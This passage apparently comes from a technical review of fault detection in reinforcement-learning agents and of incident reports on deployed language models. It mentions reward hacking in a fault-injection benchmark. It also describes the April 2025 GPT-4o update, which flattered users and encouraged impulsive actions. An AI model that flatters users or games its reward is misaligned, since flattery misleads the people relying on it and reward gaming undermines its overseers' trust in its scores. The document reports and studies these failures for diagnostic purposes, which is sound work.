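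Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. To account for this when setting the threshold, the program draws whole healthy episodes at random, joins them into simulated sequences and runs the full series of tests on each one. It picks the threshold that only 5% of these sequences cross. Sampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

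The experiments included a change to the reward that raised the penalty for effort. The new tests detected it every time, usually within a few episodes, while a test on the average reward missed it in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. But changes in gravity and mass can also trigger the new tests, so detection alone does not identify the cause. The pattern of the drop within an episode is not a reliable guide either, since a higher penalty and some changes in dynamics both lower rewards fairly evenly across the episode.

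An alarm doesn't guarantee that the agent is doing worse overall. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, rewards fell at the steps with the largest weights, and the test could detect this although the average reward had risen. With a longer pole, the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell, so the weighted sum failed to detect the change. They therefore recommend running a version of the weighted test alongside standard tests.

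### Separate detectors for rewards and transitions

To isolate a reward change, a program has to track the reward for each state and action separately. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, do this for agents that keep learning. DARLING is a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm, which it restarts whenever it detects a change in the environment. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which it picks every action at random and uses the data only to look for changes. For each state s, action a and step h of the episode, it keeps

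- a list of the rewards received there, and
- for each possible next state s′, a list of ones and zeros that records whether the agent moved to s′.

A shift in the average of a reward list suggests a reward change, and a shift in a transition list suggests a dynamics change. To find such shifts in a list of n readings between 0 and 1, the detector tries every position t at which the average might have changed and computes

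t · kl(m₁, m) + (n − t) · kl(m₂, m)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after t, m is the overall average, and kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how much two averages differ. In the experiments, it raised an alarm when the largest value exceeded ln(n^1.5/0.0045). If a list contains 20 rewards of 1.0 and the reward then drops to 0.25, the alarm goes off at the ninth lower reading.

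In a small problem, the two sets of detectors could therefore identify the cause. If the reward came from an independent instrument, both sets would usually respond to an observation change, such as two swapped state labels, or to a simultaneous change in reward and dynamics. Both can also respond to a change in dynamics alone if the reward depends on where an action leads, unless the program compares rewards separately for each next state.

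DARLING does not use this information. Whichever detector raises an alarm, it restarts the learner and erases all its lists. This would also hinder diagnosis, because the first alarm would destroy the evidence that the other detectors were still collecting. Yet the benchmark tasks would suit a test of isolation well, because different things change in different tasks. When the environment changes abruptly, only the rewards change in the grid worlds FourRoom and NRoom, while in DeepSea the action that moves the agent forward changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues measured total reward and running time, but not how often the right kind of detector responded.

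With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, DARLING needs SAH reward detectors and S²AH transition detectors:

| Problem | States | Actions | Steps | Reward detectors | Transition detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoom | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| NRoom | 84 | 4 | 18 | 6,048 | 508,032 |
| FourRoom's actions and steps, with a 10 × 10 black-and-white image as the state | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 | 10 | 5 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10⁶¹ |

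Scarce data limits the detectors long before computer memory does. Each probing episode in FourRoom adds ten rewards, spread across 1,600 lists, so an average list gains one reading every 160 probing episodes. Under the paper's formula, about one episode in 1,300 is a probing episode at the start, or roughly 40 in a run of 50,000 if nothing triggers a restart. A list needs at least 14 readings to set off an alarm, even for the clearest possible change. FourRoom's reward changes also affect goals that an agent moving at random seldom reaches. If the experiments followed the formula exactly, the detectors can hardly ever have responded to those changes. DARLING earned more reward than its competitors in every task, but in FourRoom that may be due to its underlying learning algorithm.

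A second version describes each state and action by d numbers and assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. It then needs only dH reward detectors and d²AH transition detectors, regardless of the number of states. In one benchmark with d = 10, that is 100 and 10,000. But someone must first supply numbers that satisfy this assumption, and nobody has them for a typical camera image.

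Monitoring performance instead would require fewer detectors but can be extremely insensitive. MASTER, an earlier algorithm, restarts when the learner does worse than its theoretical guarantee allows. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that, in their simplest tasks, this test could not trigger a restart until more than 10¹⁹ episodes had passed.

### Faults injected into language-model training

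In reinforcement fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A faulty reward therefore changes the policy and can leave traces in other signals. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) injected 16 types of fault into training runs on an arithmetic-style task. Their benchmark, RFT-FaultBench, contains 320 runs with obvious faults, 448 with subtler ones and 11 healthy runs.

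Four signals provide most of the evidence. Besides the reward and the length of the answers, there is the divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's words have moved from those of a fixed copy. Entropy measures how varied its choice of words is. In a healthy run, the reward rises steadily, the divergence stays bounded, entropy gradually falls and the answers keep a fairly stable length. The five families of faults disturb this pattern in different ways:

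| Family | Injected faults | Typical signature | Right type, obvious faults | Right type, subtle faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated scores, suppressed scores, reward hacking | Unusual level or trend of the reward; hacking also disturbs entropy | 95% | 40% |
| Generation | Empty, repetitive, too short or too long answers | Low reward and unusual length; for long answers, mainly length | 94% | 50% |
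| Optimisation | Exploding divergence, frozen updates, collapsing entropy | Unusual divergence and length, especially when divergence explodes | 93% | 38% |
| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable estimates, misattributed delayed rewards | Close to a healthy run | 95% | 36% |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, wrongly ended episodes | Failed calls disturb divergence and entropy; corrupted observations mainly affect length | 83% | 63% |

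(Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer earned the reward.)

The percentages are for the team's own diagnostic program, which compares each run with healthy ones and classifies how the run's signals develop over 20 training steps. Its overall results were somewhat lower than the breakdown by family implies, and it is unclear why. It identified the right fault type in 275 of the 320 obvious cases and 175 of the 448 subtle ones, where guessing among 16 types would get about 28 right. The macro-F1 score, which combines missed and wrong diagnoses for each fault type and then averages across types, was 85.51% for obvious faults and 42.16% for subtle ones.

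These results are promising, but real training runs would probably be harder to diagnose. The program learned from labelled examples of the same faults on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also kept only runs in which a checking program found the expected signature, so the benchmark excluded faults that left no clear trace. And there were only 11 healthy runs, too few to measure the false-alarm rate reliably. The detector raised a false alarm on one of them, even though its precision was 99.6%.

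The benchmark compares reward faults with corrupted observations, which few of the studies of control agents did. It cannot distinguish a new scoring function from a broken reporting channel, because both change the scores the training program receives. In reward hacking, the scoring function stays the same, but the model finds answers that score well without solving the task. A separate judge would have to check the answers to detect this.

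Diagnosis also did not reliably lead to a repair. Another language model used the diagnosis to adjust the training settings, and this made the run less abnormal in 46.25% of cases. For reward faults, the rate was 40%, and the median run became 63% more abnormal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a change to a training reward reached a very large number of people when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

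OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer second explanation, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and this probably amplified the effect. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

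This case corresponds to a new scoring function in the heated-room example. What OpenAI wanted had not changed, since its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. For users, it was an agent-side change, because they received a policy already trained with the new reward. Residuals computed after deployment might have shown that the policy had changed, but the cause was in the training process.

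Several checks before the launch failed to stop the update:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including those of behaviour.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

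None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The trial with users was also a weak check on the new reward, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well on these ratings, so the trial shared the error it was supposed to detect. OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

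The evidence for the cause is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and does not report an experiment that isolates the new reward signal. Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update was responsible, rather than, for example, a server fault. But the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

OpenAI had tested the candidate changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But the tests did not measure sycophancy, so they could not show how much each change contributed to it. A direct experiment would train one version with every change except the new signal and another with only the new signal, then measure sycophancy in both. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions, and the update contained other changes too. OpenAI published no figures for the weight given to the new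 signal or for how much more sycophantic the model became.

What people wanted from the model may also have changed. OpenAI writes that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Excessive agreement probably does more harm in such conversations than in requests to fix code. The old reward might therefore have become less suitable even without the new signal, and rolling back to the previous model would not correct that.

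## Incident reports from deployed language-model systems

Companies have published several reports on language models that got worse in service, including OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The reports show how engineers look for a cause when millions of people use a system, no program can score most of its answers, and the first sign of a fault is often a rise in complaints.

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex combines a model with a harness, the program that assembles the model's prompts, keeps the conversation history and runs the commands the model writes. Faults can arise in the harness or the servers that run the model even if the model's weights stay the same.

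### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults:

| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, longer on some cloud platforms | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
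| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
| Faulty selection of the most probable tokens | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No figure |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests to these servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had whole conversations with a degraded model while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

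An average score would miss the early stage. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, a healthy model solves 70% of them, and every misrouted task fails. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong server, the score drops by 0.56 points, which is less than its standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing the two types of server directly would reveal a gap of 70 points. At the 16% peak, the average would have dropped by 11 points, but only if the test requests passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the production system.

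Anthropic does not describe the comparison that exposed the routing fault. Its engineers did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's change, and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic's status notice from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

The corrupted probabilities were easier to recognise. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The benchmarks missed this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic rolled the change back and added a simple limit check that tests for unexpected characters. The same models on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms did not have this fault, and comparing the platforms could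 have helped to locate it.

The third fault was much harder to diagnose. After computing a probability for every possible next token, the program keeps only the most probable ones, usually up to a total of 99% or 99.9%, and picks among them at random. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If a bug drops the first, the program picks the other two 60% and 40% of the time, instead of 6% and 4%.

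In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could disagree about which token that was. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision and removed the workaround. The answers then got worse, because the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this method returned completely wrong results.

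The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could also change the result. Replaying a stored prompt might therefore miss this fault unless the replay also reproduced the batch. The clearest evidence of the fault is a short program that Anthropic shared with the TPU engineers, which returns correct results on ordinary processors. Comparing the two kinds of processor is redundancy in the strict sense, because both should find the same top tokens for any prompt.

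InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The criticism seems fair for this fault, because a test could compare the approximate method with an exact one without judging the quality of an answer, although it would have to cover the right batch sizes. Anthropic has now switched to the exact method.

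### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further changes, this time in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | It happened only after an idle hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
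| A prompt line limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | The usual evaluations showed no loss |

Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that it was forgetful and repetitive, and that their usage limits ran out faster. Anthropic believes the same bug caused the faster usage, because the shortened history no longer matched the stored copy that reduces the processing repeated requests need. The two symptoms together are much more specific evidence of a fault in handling the history than poor answers alone.

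For the prompt line, Anthropic ran a proper experiment. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and repeated a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Similar comparisons could have separated all three changes:

| Comparison | Less reasoning | Deleted history | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and direct access to the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
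| Default setting and a manual setting of "high" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sessions with and without an idle hour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt with and without the new line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dates would also have helped with the diagnosis, since none of the three changes was in effect between 11 and 15 April. But the complaints came from different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic established early on that direct access was unaffected, which narrowed the search. It does not report what share of traffic any of the changes affected.

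Some users had their own logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Tool calls are useful evidence because they record what an agent did, regardless of how it described its work. They can show when behaviour changed, but an outsider can't see which server or prompt change came with it. InfoQ also notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis.

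### Codex and a fault that survived the investigation

OpenAI had a similar wave of complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team reports that it found no single large cause, only several small ones. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers. It then tested hypotheses one at a time, often by comparing things that should have been equivalent:

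- **Hardware.** The same evaluations ran slightly worse on some older machines. A statistical model of which users kept using Codex gave some support to this, and the team retired the machines.
- **Versions.** Evaluations of every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards showed no decline.
- **Raw tokens.** Requests encoded by software versions from different months differed by two extra newline characters. The team concluded that these did not affect performance.

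The team also found that a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Claude's Thai characters had looked much the same but came from a misconfigured chip server, so the team could not have identified the cause from the symptom alone.

Another finding was that Codex performed worse with each compaction in a session, which replaces the conversation with a summary when it nearly fills the model's context window. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so average quality could decline without any new bug.

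The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer known as johnzfitch describes how a security measure removed certain settings before Codex started other programs. Without them, some programs could not find their fast mathematical libraries and silently used slow ones. The developer found the cause by comparing one of these settings in an ordinary terminal, where it was correct, and inside Codex, where it was empty. In one test, the fix cut the time for a calculation from 2.71 to 0.239 seconds.

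The faulty version, 0.43, came out on 1 October 2025, so it was among those the team had evaluated. The evaluations probably ran on machines that did not need the missing settings, so comparing old and new versions on them would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI merged a fix in January 2026 and confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold in its release notes. This fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, though, which began around 15 September.

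### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" to a training reward. ChatGPT used the word 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. The first clue was that the word was concentrated in responses from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

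The personality's own instructions asked for playful language, so this was not yet evidence that the reward was responsible. OpenAI therefore compared the scores of answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in those written with them, which suggests that the habit spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it.

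This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for the sycophancy episode, because the comparison holds the task fixed and examines one reward signal. It does not show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or a playful style that often includes them. Replacing only the word and rescoring the answer would distinguish these explanations. OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, so a later decline in mentions could not show which measure worked.

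### Failed runs in LEGO-RL

Reports on training runs can be more precise because the researchers control the whole system. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents to repair software. At the end of each run, a verification program tests the repaired code and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

In one case, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 runs had reached verification, and the recorded reasons for stopping traced the problem to the setup of the tasks, although the fall in reward alone looked like a loss of programming ability. If the other 112 runs counted as zero, an unchanged policy would have scored about 0.556 × 60/172 = 0.19. The missing runs would then explain most of the fall, and chance or harder tasks among the remaining 60 might explain the rest.

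In another case, all 1,024 runs stopped after one turn because the model's tool calls were incompatible with the program that reads them. In a third, valid tool calls disappeared as training collapsed. The researchers used that run to derive a stopping rule that would have ended it eight steps earlier.

Four of Du and colleagues' experiments started from the same model, which provided an unplanned check on the measurements. Their first validation scores should have agreed, but they differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. The difference shrank to 0.8 points once the researchers excluded runs that the software had lost.

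A further check compares the probability the model gave each token when writing it with the probability the training program later computes for it. The two probabilities correlated at 0.998 or better in a typical training step. The model sends each token through only some of its parts. The agreement got worse when the researchers deliberately sent tokens through different parts during writing and training, which served as a small fault-injection test of the check. A similar comparison between servers might have exposed Claude's corrupted probabilities.

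### Finding the failing step automatically

Reading such logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Current models probably do better.

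Even a perfect score would not be a diagnosis in the sense used here, because the benchmark requires only an agent or a step, not a class of cause. In the LEGO-RL case with 1,024 identical failures, the first step was easy to identify as the failing one, but the log entry alone would not show whether the model had written a bad tool call or the software had misread a good one.

### Where the agent ends

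How to classify these incidents depends largely on whether the harness is part of the agent or part of its environment. Users of Claude Code would naturally see it as part of the agent, but Du and colleagues treat it as part of the environment because training changes only the model.

| Incident | Harness as part of the agent | Harness as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's three server faults | Agent-side | Agent-side |
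| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Agent-side | Observation |
| Length limits in the prompt | Agent-side | Observation |
| Missing settings in Codex | Agent-side | Dynamics |
| Misread tool calls in LEGO-RL | Agent-side | Dynamics |
| Goblins | Agent-side, after a flawed training reward | The same |

The first choice puts every incident in the table into one class, which is consistent but hardly helps anyone decide what to repair. The second is more informative, but it requires a log of the exact text that enters and leaves the model, which LEGO-RL records.

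Some cases fit badly under either choice. A prompt is an input, but it also specifies what the model should aim for, so the length limits resemble a reward change even though users wanted the same thing as before. Anthropic's lower reasoning default was a deliberate agent-side change. Anthropic had measured the small loss of quality in tests but misjudged how much users would mind. More frequent compaction and failed task setups change the situations in which the agent works or starts, which are fixed in the formula for a run. They do not directly change any of the four functions.

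### Evidence chosen by the operator

Companies decide which failures to explain, so published incidents are probably a poor guide to how common each cause is. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it does not typically share as much technical detail as it did there. Faults that nobody managed to explain or that users never noticed are likely to be missing.

The operator also has an interest in the diagnosis. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, but outsiders lack the logs to confirm this. After the 2026 report, Fortune (2026) found users who felt "gaslit" by the company and did not trust its explanation. Johnzfitch had an interest in being credited with the discovery, but published a test that others could repeat.

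Few of the reports describe engineers reintroducing the fault to see whether the symptoms returned. The prompt experiment comes closest, although a 3% drop on one evaluation does not show how many complaints the prompt line caused. Recovery after a rollback is weaker evidence, especially when several fixes are deployed within days of each other. Anthropic wrote in its status notice of 9 September 2025 that a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 had also affected Sonnet 4. In the full report eight days later, it said only that the selection fault might have affected Sonnet 4, because engineers had been unable to reproduce it there.

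Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published complaint counts from before and after each fix. Those counts could have shown whether another fault remained, as one did in Codex until January 2026.
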